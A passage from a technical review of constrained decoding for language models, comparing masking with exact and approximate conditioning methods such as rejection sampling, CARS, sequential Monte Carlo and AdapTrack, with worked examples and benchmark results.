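Conditioning is the standard way to revise beliefs after learning something, and some researchers describe output constraints in these terms. Loula and colleagues treat the unconstrained model as a prior, the constraint as a likelihood and the exact distribution as the posterior. According to Nie and colleagues, users implicitly trust that constrained outputs represent the model's "beliefs conditioned on grammaticality". Constraining outputs and revising beliefs use the same mathematics, but whether we should believe the result depends on whether the constraint contains information about the world.

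One difficulty is that the model assigns probabilities to text. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model's probability of producing a word is different from the probability of the event the word describes. It also argues that, without a separately trained estimator, the sound way to get the event's probability is to have the model state it. In the review example, "cannot tell" describes the evidence, and the customer could have been either pleased or annoyed. Forbidding the phrase adds no information about the customer's mood, so it gives no reason to say anything more definite.

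Even when the probabilities do concern the world, conditioning can mislead. According to Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities*, someone who hears that "the truth is in set U" may simply condition on U only if the statement is accurate and the chance of hearing it is the same whichever member of U is true. The Monty Hall puzzle violates the second requirement. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Conditioning on "not door 3" makes doors 1 and 2 equally likely. But the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, and could have opened door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. If a host with a choice picks at random, the car is behind door 2 two times in three.

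A schema that a developer writes before seeing any data passes the second test, since it is the same whatever the truth is, but it may well fail the first. If the developer would have supplied the same list for a review whose author felt neither pleased nor annoyed, the list carries no information about this review, and the model should not revise its probabilities. Other constraints do express something true about the answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are always integers from 0 to 999, so a model can properly condition on that range. Multiple-choice questions are closer to Monty Hall, because the examiner picks the wrong options with the right one in mind.

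*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a related mistake, in which a model treats its own choices as evidence. In the paper's example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model chooses for itself, it picks at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the chosen box always contained it in the records, even though the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues add that conditioning on a goal one has chosen causes the same kind of delusion.

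A demand for a definite label is a goal of this sort, and exact conditioning can carry its influence backwards into earlier text. Suppose the shop's schema asks for a free-text summary of the review before the label. (The numbers are again invented, with the same valid mass of 0.10.)

| Summary | Unconstrained model | Chance that "positive" or "negative" follows | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
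| "States the delivery day" | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| "Pleased with the delivery" | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Masking doesn't affect the summary, because both versions are valid text. It only forces a label at the end. Nine times in ten, a reader would see an accurate summary next to a label it doesn't support, and might notice the mismatch. Exact conditioning makes the output more coherent but less true, because it favours summaries that lead naturally to a definite label. The summary falsely describes the customer as pleased 82 percent of the time.

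Kim and colleagues describe the same backward influence when a constraint bans the word "malaria". Exact conditioning has to make openings such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely, because they lead to the banned word. With masking, the model would write the opening as usual and then end it with something else. Exact conditioning usually produces more natural text, but it may drop the warning about mosquitoes.

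## Exact and approximate ways to condition on a constraint

Exact conditioning would be simple if software could compute future validity, the chance that the text so far will lead to a valid output. It usually can't, so researchers either discard invalid drafts or estimate future validity. Both approaches can remove at most sampler bias, because no sampler can produce an answer that the constraint excludes.

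The *Jane Eyre* example is small enough to try most of the methods on. The model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to Emily Brontë (who is not on the list), 0.44 to Charlotte Brontë and 0.01 to Emily Dickinson. It answers "Emily Dickinson" 2.2 percent of the time with exact conditioning and 56 percent of the time with masking. The percentages below for other methods follow from the same three probabilities.

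### Rejection sampling with a record of failures

Rejection sampling runs the unconstrained model until it produces a valid output. It needs 1/Z drafts on average, with no upper limit. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write test scripts for the database program SQLite that had to follow a grammar. Only 2 of 500 drafts were valid, or about 250 drafts per usable script. Longer outputs need more drafts. Melcer and colleagues consider a model that breaks the rule with a fixed probability at every token. If that probability is 1 percent, a valid text of 300 tokens takes about 20 drafts on average, and one of 1,000 tokens takes about 23,000.

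When a draft fails, adaptive rejection sampling finds the draft's shortest opening that no valid text begins with, and excludes that opening from all future drafts. This removes only invalid text, so valid outputs keep their relative probabilities and the method remains exact. But it can still need many drafts, because each failure rules out only one opening, and at many points in a structured output nearly all of the model's 100,000 or more tokens are invalid.

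Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling (CARS), designed by Parys and colleagues, gets much more information from each draft by using a grammar checker's ability to test the whole vocabulary at once. For every position in a draft, up to the first error, CARS records all the tokens that would have been invalid there, including those the model didn't pick. It does this even when the draft is valid.

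Their example is a grammar for sums of 0s and 1s, such as 1+0+1. If the model drafts 0+++, the draft becomes invalid at 0++. Adaptive rejection sampling then removes 0++, which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.09, in the example. CARS also removes the invalid first tokens, such as + and 2, which have a total probability of 0.30, and the invalid tokens after 0, such as a second digit, which have about 0.25. It therefore removes a total probability of about 0.64 after one failure.

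CARS stores these openings in a trie, a tree in which texts that start the same way share a path. Each point u in the tree carries a number, the probability that the model, continuing from u, avoids everything on record as invalid. The number is 0 for a recorded invalid opening and 1 for an opening with no recorded failures beyond it. Everywhere else it is

$$p_u = \sum_a P(a \mid u)\, p_{ua}$$

where a runs over the possible next tokens and ua is the text u followed by a. When one number drops to 0, CARS recalculates those on the path back to the start. The next draft then picks token a after u with probability

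$$P(a \mid u) \times \frac{p_{ua}}{p_u}$$

Masking lacks this backward step. In CARS, a first draft of "Emily Brontë" lowers the number for "Emily" from 1 to 0.018, so the next draft starts with "Emily" 2.2 percent of the time rather than 56 percent. CARS also discards the failed draft instead of repairing it, so even its first accepted answer follows the exact distribution. In this example, CARS needs 1.55 drafts on average, compared with 2.22 for plain rejection sampling.

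The saving is larger on real grammars. Parys and colleagues tried to generate 100 valid XML files for fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it many varied inputs. Plain and adaptive rejection sampling failed to produce them in 2,000 drafts, while CARS took 440. The unconstrained model already got the syntax right half the time in SQL, a language for database queries. CARS needed 1.11 drafts per SQL query, and rejection sampling needed 2.06.

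Parys and colleagues also report that the KL divergence of CARS on SQL queries was 3.2 times lower than that of masking. This ratio doesn't directly compare the methods' sampler bias. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a real grammar, so they measure how far each method's samples diverge from the unconstrained model, as Park and colleagues did. Even an exact sampler scores −log Z on that measure, rather than zero. In the *Jane Eyre* example, masking would score 3.25 bits and exact conditioning 1.15, so exact conditioning would look only 2.8 times better even though it has no sampler bias.

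CARS works badly when invalid outputs have little in common. Parys and colleagues give the example of a constraint that requires a particular token at position 20. A failed draft shows which tokens are invalid after its first 19, but the next draft will probably start with a different sequence of 19, so CARS can't use what it recorded. In one of their SQL fuzzing tests, no exact method produced 100 valid files in 2,000 drafts with either Qwen model. With Llama, only a simpler variant that removes invalid first tokens succeeded. This may have been luck, since CARS removes those tokens too.

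The record also applies to only one prompt, because it contains the model's probabilities for that prompt. This suits fuzzing, where one prompt has to yield hundreds of files, but an application that extracts data from emails has to start a new record for each one.

### Why a simple constraint is still hard

Some constraints are regular, which means that a finite-state machine can check them. If the language model were as simple as that machine, software could take an exact shortcut, working backwards from the end of the text and computing future validity once for each state.

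A rule might require a string of three binary digits to contain exactly one 1. The machine is in the same state after 01 and after 10, because in both cases the last digit must be 0. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each step, future validity is 1/2 in both cases. But if the model tends to alternate, it might write 0 with probability 0.9 after 01 and only 0.1 after 10. Future validity then equals those probabilities, so the machine's state alone doesn't determine it.

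When a language model writes from left to right, each prediction depends on the whole text so far. Parys and colleagues conclude that exact sampling has to deal with individual openings even when the constraint is regular.

### What "exact" means for a diffusion model

Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks, predict every position at once, keep some of the predicted tokens, blank out the rest and repeat. Within one step, the model predicts each position independently of the others, so ordinary masking cannot guarantee valid output. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, point out that "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, so a decimal point is acceptable in either position, but choosing each character separately can produce "..".

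The same independence makes the backward calculation possible, because a token's probability within a step doesn't depend on its neighbours. Dang and Ermon combine the model's prediction with a finite-state machine and sample complete valid texts from the result. The simplest way to do this takes as many sequential operations as the text has tokens. They repeatedly split the text in half and process the halves in parallel, which cuts the number to roughly the logarithm of the length. On a function-calling test, the procedure added less than 5 percent to the running time.

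Their sampler is exact for the model's prediction at each step but not for the distribution of finished texts, which Dang and Ermon say is intractable to sample from under a constraint. The difference can be small. Suppose a diffusion model with the *Jane Eyre* probabilities fills in the first and last names in one step. It gives "Emily" a probability of 0.56 and, independently, "Dickinson" 0.01, so "Emily Dickinson" has a probability of 0.0056, while "Charlotte Brontë" has 0.4356. With the original list, the sampler would answer "Emily Dickinson" 1.3 percent of the time, close to the correct 2.2 percent.

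But suppose the list held only "Emily Dickinson" and "Charlotte Dickinson". The sampler would return "Charlotte Dickinson" 44 percent of the time, although the model has never linked those two names. Choosing the surname first and then predicting the first name again would avoid the mistake. The quality of the result therefore depends on how many related positions the model fills in at once.

The method also needs a finite-state machine, so it doesn't cover grammars with unlimited nesting. If the machine can accept the same text by several routes, the method gives that text extra weight.

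### Correcting the mask from earlier samples

Park and colleagues proposed Adaptive Sampling with Approximate expected futures (ASAp) to fix the problem when they first described it. ASAp keeps a tree much like that of CARS but draws every sample with the mask on. It initially treats every allowed opening as having a future validity of 1, as masking does. After each sample, it works back from the end of the text, lowers the estimates to account for the tokens the mask removed, and uses the new estimates for the next sample. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true future validity and converge to it as samples accumulate.

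ASAp discards no drafts, because every sample satisfies the constraint, but its early samples are biased. In the *Jane Eyre* example, its first answer is drawn by masking alone, so it is "Emily Dickinson" 56 percent of the time. That figure falls to 26 percent for the second answer and 13 percent for the third.

ASAp doesn't always improve steadily. Suppose an output can start with A, at probability 0.9, or B, at 0.1, and the future validity of both is 0.01. Masking causes no distortion here because the two future validities are equal, and it picks A 90 percent of the time. ASAp probably picks A first and cuts its estimate of A's future validity to 0.01, while its estimate for B stays at the initial value of 1. It then picks B 92 percent of the time on the second sample. ASAp favors openings it hasn't explored because it has corrected the estimates only for those it has.

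Something like this may explain ASAp's mixed results. After 2,000 samples per problem, Park and colleagues found ASAp closer than masking to the correct averages on two kinds of programming problem and slightly further away on sentence parsing. On some problems the KL divergence had barely changed. For the SQLite scripts, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than masked ones. Özgü and colleagues also stopped at 100 samples, and ASAp did worse than masking on 11 of their 14 grammars for bit-vector problems (small programming puzzles about binary numbers). On a full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample.

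The version of ASAp that Melcer and colleagues describe as exact is really adaptive rejection sampling, because it throws away each invalid draft and starts again. Their description therefore doesn't contradict the account above. Their figures for "ASAp" show exact results that take a lot of computation, and shouldn't be mixed with those of Park and colleagues.

### Turning feasible masses into weights

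Importance sampling undoes the division in the masking formula by giving each masked output a weight equal to the product of its feasible masses:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \alpha_1 \times \alpha_2 \times \cdots \times \alpha_n$$

As before, p is the unconstrained model and q is the model with masking. The software generates several masked drafts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Loula and colleagues note that the weights require no extra computation, because the decoder has already summed the probabilities of the allowed tokens to rescale them.

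The weight of "Charlotte Brontë" is 1, since the mask removes nothing as the model writes her name. The weight of "Emily Dickinson" is 0.018. Suppose six of ten drafts name Dickinson and four name Charlotte. The total weights are 0.107 for Dickinson and 4 for Charlotte, so the software picks Charlotte 97 percent of the time. Averaged over every possible set of ten drafts, the answer is "Emily Dickinson" 3.2 percent of the time. With only two drafts the figure is 32 percent, mainly because both drafts often name Dickinson, which leaves no other name to choose.

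The average weight estimates the valid mass Z, so it is useful even when there is no sampler bias to correct. This is true in the earlier example of a review that reads only "Arrived on Tuesday", where each masked label has a weight of 0.10. A developer who logged the weights would see that, without the mask, the model would write something other than an allowed label nine times out of ten, but the weights would not show what it would write.

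Importance sampling needs many drafts when the masked distribution is far from the target. Loula and colleagues cite a result that the number needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the two, so each additional bit of divergence roughly doubles it. Importance sampling also completes every draft before using the weights, even when a draft has gone hopelessly wrong by its second line.

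Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lew and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, uses the weights during generation. It writes a group of drafts side by side, which the literature calls particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend: add one token to each unfinished draft, with the mask on.
2. Reweight: multiply each draft's weight by the feasible mass at that step.
3. Resample: draw a new group from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that good drafts appear several times and bad ones vanish, then give all of them the same weight.

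Resampling at every token would needlessly reduce the variety of drafts, so Loula and colleagues resample only when the weights have become very uneven. They measure unevenness by the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the six Dickinsons and four Charlottes, it is 4.2, so the six Dickinsons carry little weight. A typical rule is to resample when the effective sample size falls below a third of the number of drafts.

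Loula and colleagues compared the methods using ten drafts on one representative problem from each of four fields. Their target also included task-specific checks, such as running the code written so far. Weighted methods came significantly closer to this target than unweighted masking in all four fields. Resampling improved the match further for data-science code and for stating the goals of planning problems, but made no significant difference for molecules or SQL.

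The weights reflect a problem only after it has occurred. A draft that starts with "Emily" keeps its full weight until the mask blocks "Brontë", and by then resampling may have removed drafts that would have ended better. The weights also don't prevent outputs from running past a length limit. Dang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a limit of 128 tokens for function calls in JSON. With masked proposals, increasing the number of drafts from 4 to 16 raised the share of valid outputs only from 95.3 to 95.4 percent. They fixed this with a stricter mask that also blocks any token after which the output can't finish within the limit. All outputs were then valid, and generation took 1.10 times as long as without a constraint, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary masking.

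### Accepting or refusing a new draft

Markov chain Monte Carlo works on one output at a time. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked output x, cut it at some point and let the masked model write a new ending, which gives a proposal x′. They then accept the proposal with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')\, g(x \mid x')}{p(x)\, g(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

and otherwise keep x. Here g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method in statistics. It needs only the ratio of two probabilities under the model, so the unknown Z cancels.

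They tried three ways of choosing the cut: at random, with a preference for places where the model was uncertain, or always at the beginning. With the last choice, the proposal is a fresh masked output, and the fraction in the rule reduces to w(x′)/w(x), the ratio of the two importance weights. A chain that holds "Emily Dickinson" therefore always accepts "Charlotte Brontë", while one that holds Brontë accepts Dickinson with probability 0.018. The chance of ending on Dickinson is 4.9 percent after five steps and 2.4 percent after ten.

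Every output along the way is valid, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distribution gets steadily closer to the exact one. On bit-vector problems, ten steps of complete restarts reduced the KL divergence by a factor of about 5 compared with masking. The other two ways of cutting, which keep part of the old text, reduced it by factors of 2.1 and 2.4. (They too measure divergence from the unconstrained model, so the reduction in sampler bias itself was larger.)

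Parys and colleagues point out that nothing indicates when the chain has run long enough. For complete restarts, though, the valid mass Z gives a bound. Masking never makes a valid output less likely than it is under the unconstrained model, so, under the acceptance rule, each step is at least as good as making an exact draw with probability Z. The total variation distance from exact conditioning after k steps is therefore at most (1 − Z)ᵏ. With Z at 0.45, ten steps bring it below 0.003. With the SQLite scripts, where Z was about 0.004, the bound after ten steps is still 0.96. The chain may have done far better than that, but there is no guarantee that it did. Rejection sampling also becomes impractical when Z is this small.

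### Going back only part of the way

When a draft breaks the rule, rejection sampling goes back to the beginning and masking goes back one token. Melcer and colleagues' Approximately Aligned Decoding goes back to a point in between. It removes the failed text from the distribution, as adaptive rejection sampling does, then checks the draft from the start to decide how much to keep. Each token is kept with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one, or always kept if its probability has risen. At the first rejected token, the model picks a replacement and continues. Speculative decoding uses the same test to decide which drafted tokens to accept.

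Suppose the draft is "Emily Brontë". Removing it lowers the probability of "Emily" from 0.56 to 0.022, so the method keeps "Emily" 4 percent of the time and otherwise replaces it with "Charlotte". Overall, it answers "Emily Dickinson" 3.2 percent of the time. The small excess arises because the method runs the test only after an error, so it always keeps "Emily Dickinson" when the model writes that first.

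Melcer and colleagues measured the bias in a simulation with three letters and strings of length three, where they could compute the exact distribution. With AAA and AAC forbidden, the KL divergence was 0.043 for masking and 0.016 for their method, while rejection with a record of failures matched the exact distribution up to sampling noise. On a much harder task, writing up to 200 tokens without a given vowel, their method called the model 4.2 times per token of output. The exact method averaged 321 calls per token and often hit the limit of 2,000 calls after a few words. For example, its history of artificial intelligence without the letter A ended after "History of Intelligence".

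AdapTrack, by Li and colleagues, reconsiders its earlier choices at each new point in the text, not only after an error. It checks which next tokens are invalid, updates the probabilities of all earlier choices and decides at random whether to keep each one. In their PyTorch example, once the software finds that "rank" can't follow "matrix", AdapTrack keeps "matrix" with a probability of about 0.9 percent (0.55/60.46) and otherwise starts again with another token, most likely "linalg". In the *Jane Eyre* example, the same procedure gives exactly the correct 2.2 percent.

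Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack's output matches the model's own distribution under the constraint, given what has been discovered so far in the run. In their experiments with 2,000 samples per problem, its output was also significantly closer to the correct distribution than that of earlier methods. The amount of computation is harder to predict, since the decoder may go back many times during a long output. They therefore tested a limit on how far back it may go, and found short distances sufficient on two sets of tasks that involve calling library functions. With such a limit, the decoder can't correct a mistake made much earlier, and the proof no longer applies.

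### Estimating future validity with a smaller model

A hidden Markov model is a much simpler model of text that summarizes everything so far as one of a fixed number of hidden states. If we train one to imitate the language model, we can compute exactly how likely the imitation is to satisfy the constraint after each possible next token, then multiply the language model's probability for that token by the result.

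Even a rough approximation can help. If it estimated the future validity of "Emily" at 0.05 instead of 0.018, the decoder would start with "Emily" 6 percent of the time, which is nearly three times the correct rate but far below 56 percent.

According to Dang and colleagues, GeLaTo (2023) was the first system to use a hidden Markov model in this way, and it could handle only keyword constraints. Its successor, Ctrl-G (2024), accepts any deterministic finite-state machine, which is in exactly one state at a time. Dang and colleagues extend the approach to nondeterministic machines, which can be in several states at once and so need far fewer states in total. Their machine for SQL had about 8,000 states when it read single characters, while the deterministic equivalent had 57,000. When they built the machines to read the model's tokens instead, the deterministic version ran out of memory.

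Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues point out that neither GeLaTo nor Ctrl-G converges to the exact distribution, however long it runs, because the hidden Markov model imitates the language model imperfectly. Dang and colleagues use the hidden Markov model to propose tokens inside sequential Monte Carlo, whose weights correct the errors. They can also include the hidden Markov model's estimate of future validity in the weights, so that a draft loses weight as soon as it begins with "Emily". Creating the training data took about two hours on one high-end graphics processor, and training took up to three more. Generation was 3.1 to 10.2 times slower than without a constraint, depending on the number of hidden states.

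SHIM, which Özgü and colleagues published in August 2026, needs much less computation. It predicts whether the finished output will be valid, using information that the masking software already has: the parser's position in the grammar, the progress through the current word or symbol, and the candidate token. To train it, they had the unconstrained model write 1,000 outputs per grammar and labeled every token by whether its finished output was valid. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the label, which took at most five minutes. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each allowed token by its predicted chance of leading to a valid output, then rescales as usual.

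On the 14 bit-vector grammars, the average KL divergence was 0.038 for this version of SHIM, 0.165 for masking and 0.351 for ASAp. They took an average of 2.5, 3.0 and 16.6 seconds per output, respectively. SHIM was probably faster than masking because it avoids openings that force long continuations. In a smaller test of speed alone, Markov chain Monte Carlo took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output, and CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return its first valid output.

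SHIM does not guarantee fidelity, and masking beat it on two of the 14 grammars and one of four SQL queries. Like the finite-state machine in the three-digit example, it can't distinguish between two texts at the same point in the grammar, so it gives them the same correction even if the model would continue them differently. It can also have too few valid examples to train on. Only 0.4 percent of free outputs were valid for the SQLite scripts, so 1,000 outputs would include about four.

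Özgü and colleagues measure divergence in a way that probably makes masking look better than it is. They compare the distributions only on valid outputs that appeared in 1,000 unconstrained samples from the model. Masking's worst outputs are ones the model would almost never write by itself, such as 00000 in Park and colleagues' test with Mixtral, so the comparison leaves them out. Özgü and colleagues also measure divergence from the exact distribution to the method, while Park, Anaya Gonzalez and Parys measure it from the method to the unconstrained model, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

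*GrammarRL* (2026) moves all the extra computation into training by changing the language model. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that are likely given the input under a frozen copy of the original model, and from which that copy could reconstruct the input. Each reward alone leads to a different kind of degenerate output. After training, greedy decoding with a mask is enough, whereas the importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo methods it was compared with generated ten times as much text. But training changes the model's probabilities to increase the combined reward, so the method doesn't approximate exact conditioning on the original model.

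### Guarantees, costs and failures

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact | 1/Z drafts on average | Valid outputs are rare |
| CARS | Exact, and the success rate never falls | Fewer drafts, with most of the saving on repeated prompts | Invalid outputs share few openings |
| Per-step conditioning for diffusion models | Valid, and exact for each step's prediction | Under 5 percent more time in one test | The model fills in related positions together |
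| ASAp | Valid, and exact in the limit | Often thousands of samples | Early samples, which can be worse than masking |
| Importance sampling | Exact in the limit | One masked run per draft | No draft contains a likely answer |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Exact in the limit | One masked run per draft, side by side | Good drafts vanish before the weights reveal their worth |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Valid, and steadily closer to exact | A full or partial masked run per step | Z is small, and nothing shows when to stop |
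| Approximately Aligned Decoding | Valid, with less bias than masking in tests | 1.1 to 4.2 model calls per token on real tasks | Unlikely outputs that cause no error on the way |
| AdapTrack | Matches the constrained model, given what the run has discovered | Unpredictable backtracking | The wrong turn lies beyond the limit on backtracking |
| Hidden Markov model with sequential Monte Carlo | Valid within a token limit, and exact in the limit | Hours of preparation, then 3 to 10 times slower | Grammars too complex for a finite-state machine |
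| SHIM | Valid whenever masking is | 1,000 free samples per grammar, then about the speed of masking | Future validity depends on content that the parser doesn't track |

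## Whether better sampling gives more correct answers

Correcting sampler bias usually raises the share of correct answers by a few percentage points. The gain can be far larger when the model's preferred wording starts with permitted text but later includes a forbidden token. On some tasks, though, a corrected sampler does worse than plain masking. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks such as code, database queries and chemistry, where software can check the answers.

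### Database queries

In the Spider benchmark, a model reads a question about a database, such as how many concerts there are for each stadium, and writes an SQL query to answer it. The query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query. Three groups have compared samplers on Spider, all with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

Parys and colleagues ran the cleanest of these tests. On 1,034 questions, the model answered 52.5 percent correctly with masking and 57.8 percent with CARS, their exact method, a difference of about 55 questions. The model and the grammar were the same, so the difference comes from the sampler. Plain rejection sampling scored 57.6 percent, which is a useful check because two exact methods should differ only by chance. Each method's score varied by little more than a point over four runs. Markov chain Monte Carlo (56.9 percent) and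 a form of sequential Monte Carlo (56.7 percent) came close to the exact methods, but they used ten samples per question.

Loula and colleagues generate ten masked drafts per question and report how often a draft drawn from the ten is correct. Drawing each draft with equal probability matches ordinary masking and gives 55.9 percent accuracy. Drawing drafts in proportion to their importance weights, which correct the bias that masking introduces, gives 59.7 percent. The unconstrained model scored 53.1 percent, so masking added 2.8 percentage points and the correction added another 3.8.

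Dang and colleagues report the largest gain, on a random sample of 500 questions. Sequential Monte Carlo with eight drafts was right 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 59.8 percent for a single masked draft. Some of that gain may come from having eight drafts to choose from, regardless of how they are weighted.

| Comparison on Spider | Masking | Corrected sampling | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
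| Parys and colleagues, CARS | 52.5% | 57.8% | 5.3 |
| Loula and colleagues, ten weighted drafts | 55.9% | 59.7% | 3.8 |
| Dang and colleagues, sequential Monte Carlo with eight drafts | 59.8% | 67.2% | 7.4 |

A rough correction can also lower accuracy. When Dang and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to steer a single draft, accuracy fell to 56.2 percent, lower than with plain masking. With eight weighted drafts, the same hidden Markov model reached 69.1 percent.

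In their function-call tests, accuracy with 16 drafts was 69.7 percent using ordinary masking and 71.6 percent using the hidden Markov model. Part of that gain comes from finishing within the length limit, which ordinary masking doesn't guarantee, rather than from choosing a better output.

### Molecules and planning goals

Loula and colleagues repeated their comparison on other tasks. In one, the model reads a description of a block-stacking problem and must state the goal in a formal planning language. In another, it writes new molecules in a chemical notation, and software rates from 0 to 1 how much they resemble drugs. They also tested each sampler with an added check on the drafts' content.

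| Task | Unconstrained | Masking | Masking with weights | Weights, content check and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries, share correct | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |
| Planning goals, share correct | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
| Molecules, average drug-likeness | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |

Masking beat the unconstrained model on all three tasks. This was expected for SQL and planning goals, because rescaling the probabilities of the allowed tokens never makes a permitted answer less likely. Adding the weights improved results further for SQL and molecules but made no significant difference for planning goals. Perhaps this is because the model gets only 8 percent of the goals right, so restoring its original probabilities does little to favor correct answers.

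Loula and colleagues call the gains from the weights modest compared with those from the other parts of their system. The gains are smaller because the weights only recover preferences the model already had, whereas the content checks add information about the right answer. For planning goals, for example, the software runs a plan known to be correct and tests whether the model's stated goal matches the outcome. With the checks in place, adding the weights still improved the SQL results but had no effect on the results for goals or molecules.

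The molecule tests by Parys and colleagues are stronger evidence for exact sampling. They asked Llama 3.1 for molecules from three chemical classes, such as acrylates, and enforced both the notation and the defining group of atoms. RDKit, a chemistry program, could parse 87 percent of the molecules from CARS and 70 percent of those from masking. The share that belonged to the requested class was 85 percent for CARS and 72 percent for masking. All these molecules satisfied the grammar, so masking's additional failures are chemical mistakes that the grammar doesn't rule out. Masking apparently suppresses some of the chemistry the model has learned. The standard deviations were 9 to 16 points, however, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

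### Function names and short programs

The biggest differences come from tests of AdapTrack, the method that goes back and revises earlier tokens. Li and colleagues collected 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Version 2 still has them, but under longer names, so `losses.mean_pairwise_squared_error` became `compat.v1.losses.mean_pairwise_squared_error`. The model must complete a line of code that calls one of these functions, but the code doesn't show which version the programmer is using. Only the mask contains the list of names that exist in that version.

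A model that expects version 1 will want to start with "losses", which the mask for version 2 allows before blocking the rest of the name. These are the results for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B when it always picks the most likely token:

| Test | Unconstrained | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow functions, version 1 | 61.6% | 66.1% | 80.2% |
| TensorFlow functions, version 2 | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
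| The same functions in real code from GitHub | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

Always picking the most likely token makes the problem worse because the model repeats the same mistake every time. With sampling, it may start differently. When Li and colleagues drew 20 samples for version 2 and counted a success if any of them was right, masking reached 60.9 percent and AdapTrack 82.8 percent. The 21.9-point gap is still wide, but much narrower than the 36-point gap for a single answer.

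They chose these functions to provoke the problem, so the TensorFlow results are weak evidence of how common it is. HumanEval and MBPP better represent ordinary programming. The constraint there was a type checker, which tests whether a program uses numbers, text and other kinds of value consistently. With Qwen, AdapTrack scored 4 to 5 points higher than masking. With StarCoder2, another model of about the same size, it scored less than 1 point higher on HumanEval.

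StarCoder2 also did worse on MBPP with a constraint, solving 56.7 percent of the problems without one, 52.1 percent with masking and 54.4 percent with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the type checker. If the unconstrained model's most likely program is correct and the checker permits all of it, masking will produce the same program. The checker must therefore have rejected some working programs, which is a case of exclusion. AdapTrack recovered only half of the loss.

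### Mixed results from an imperfect correction

Park and colleagues counted correct programs among 2,000 samples for each of 30 small programming problems. On problems about binary numbers, their sampler ASAp typically produced correct programs 38 percent more often than masking. On text-processing problems that both methods could solve, it typically produced them 73 percent less often.

The results behind these averages varied widely between problems. On one text problem about combining names, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking only 12. On another, which required turning "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.", ASAp produced 69 and masking 363. Park and colleagues explain that both methods were far from the exact distribution on the second problem, but masking happened to be biased toward the model's most likely output. ASAp's lower score there therefore reflects its slow convergence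 more than a weakness of exact conditioning. Across all the problems, the two methods solved almost the same ones at least once, and Park and colleagues conclude that ASAp had no strong effect on solving the tasks.

*GrammarRL* reports a loss for sequential Monte Carlo. It compares several samplers on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, using three tasks:

- translating English into glosses, the capitalized words that represent signs in written sign language, from a list of 16,120
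- sorting scientific abstracts into research fields
- finding the people, organizations and places in a sentence, with answers from a list of 8,804 names

Higher scores are better on both BLEU and F1. BLEU measures how closely a translation overlaps with a reference, and F1 falls when the model gives wrong items or misses right ones.

| Method | Glosses (BLEU) | Research fields (F1) | Names (F1) |
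|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, most likely token | 0.339 | 0.388 | 0.434 |
| Masking with beam search | 0.380 | 0.386 | 0.586 |
| Ten masked drafts, ranked by fit to the source | 0.346 | 0.430 | 0.488 |
| The same ten drafts, with importance weights as well | 0.302 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with task-specific checks | 0.236 | not tested | 0.578 |
| Retrained model, most likely token | 0.554 | 0.400 | 0.577 |

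Beam search keeps several unfinished outputs at each step and returns the most likely finished output it finds. "Fit to the source" is the probability that the model would reconstruct the original input from the draft.

Sequential Monte Carlo did much better on names than always choosing the most likely token, but much worse on glosses. Neither result isolates the effect of exact conditioning. The sequential Monte Carlo runs added hand-written penalties, for instance for a name that doesn't appear in the sentence, which changed the target distribution. They also sampled at random from a very small model, and random sampling introduces mistakes that always choosing the most likely token avoids. The two rows that share ten drafts make a fairer comparison because they differ only in how the final answer is picked. Adding the weights helped slightly on research fields and names but hurt on glosses.

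One gloss translation shows why a more likely output can be worse. The model's most likely first token was "THE", at 82 percent. The list of allowed glosses didn't include "THE", so the mask forced the model to complete it as "THEREFORE-DESC". This happened twice, but the rest of the sentence was mostly right, and the BLEU score was 57 out of 100. Beam search avoided this error by starting with "EU", but it replaced three meaningful words with the placeholder "X" and dropped others, and its BLEU score was 11. The model gave this nearly empty translation almost the same probability as the correct one. Exact conditioning would preserve the ratio between those probabilities, so it would produce the bad translation nearly as often as the correct one.

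### When the choice of sampler matters

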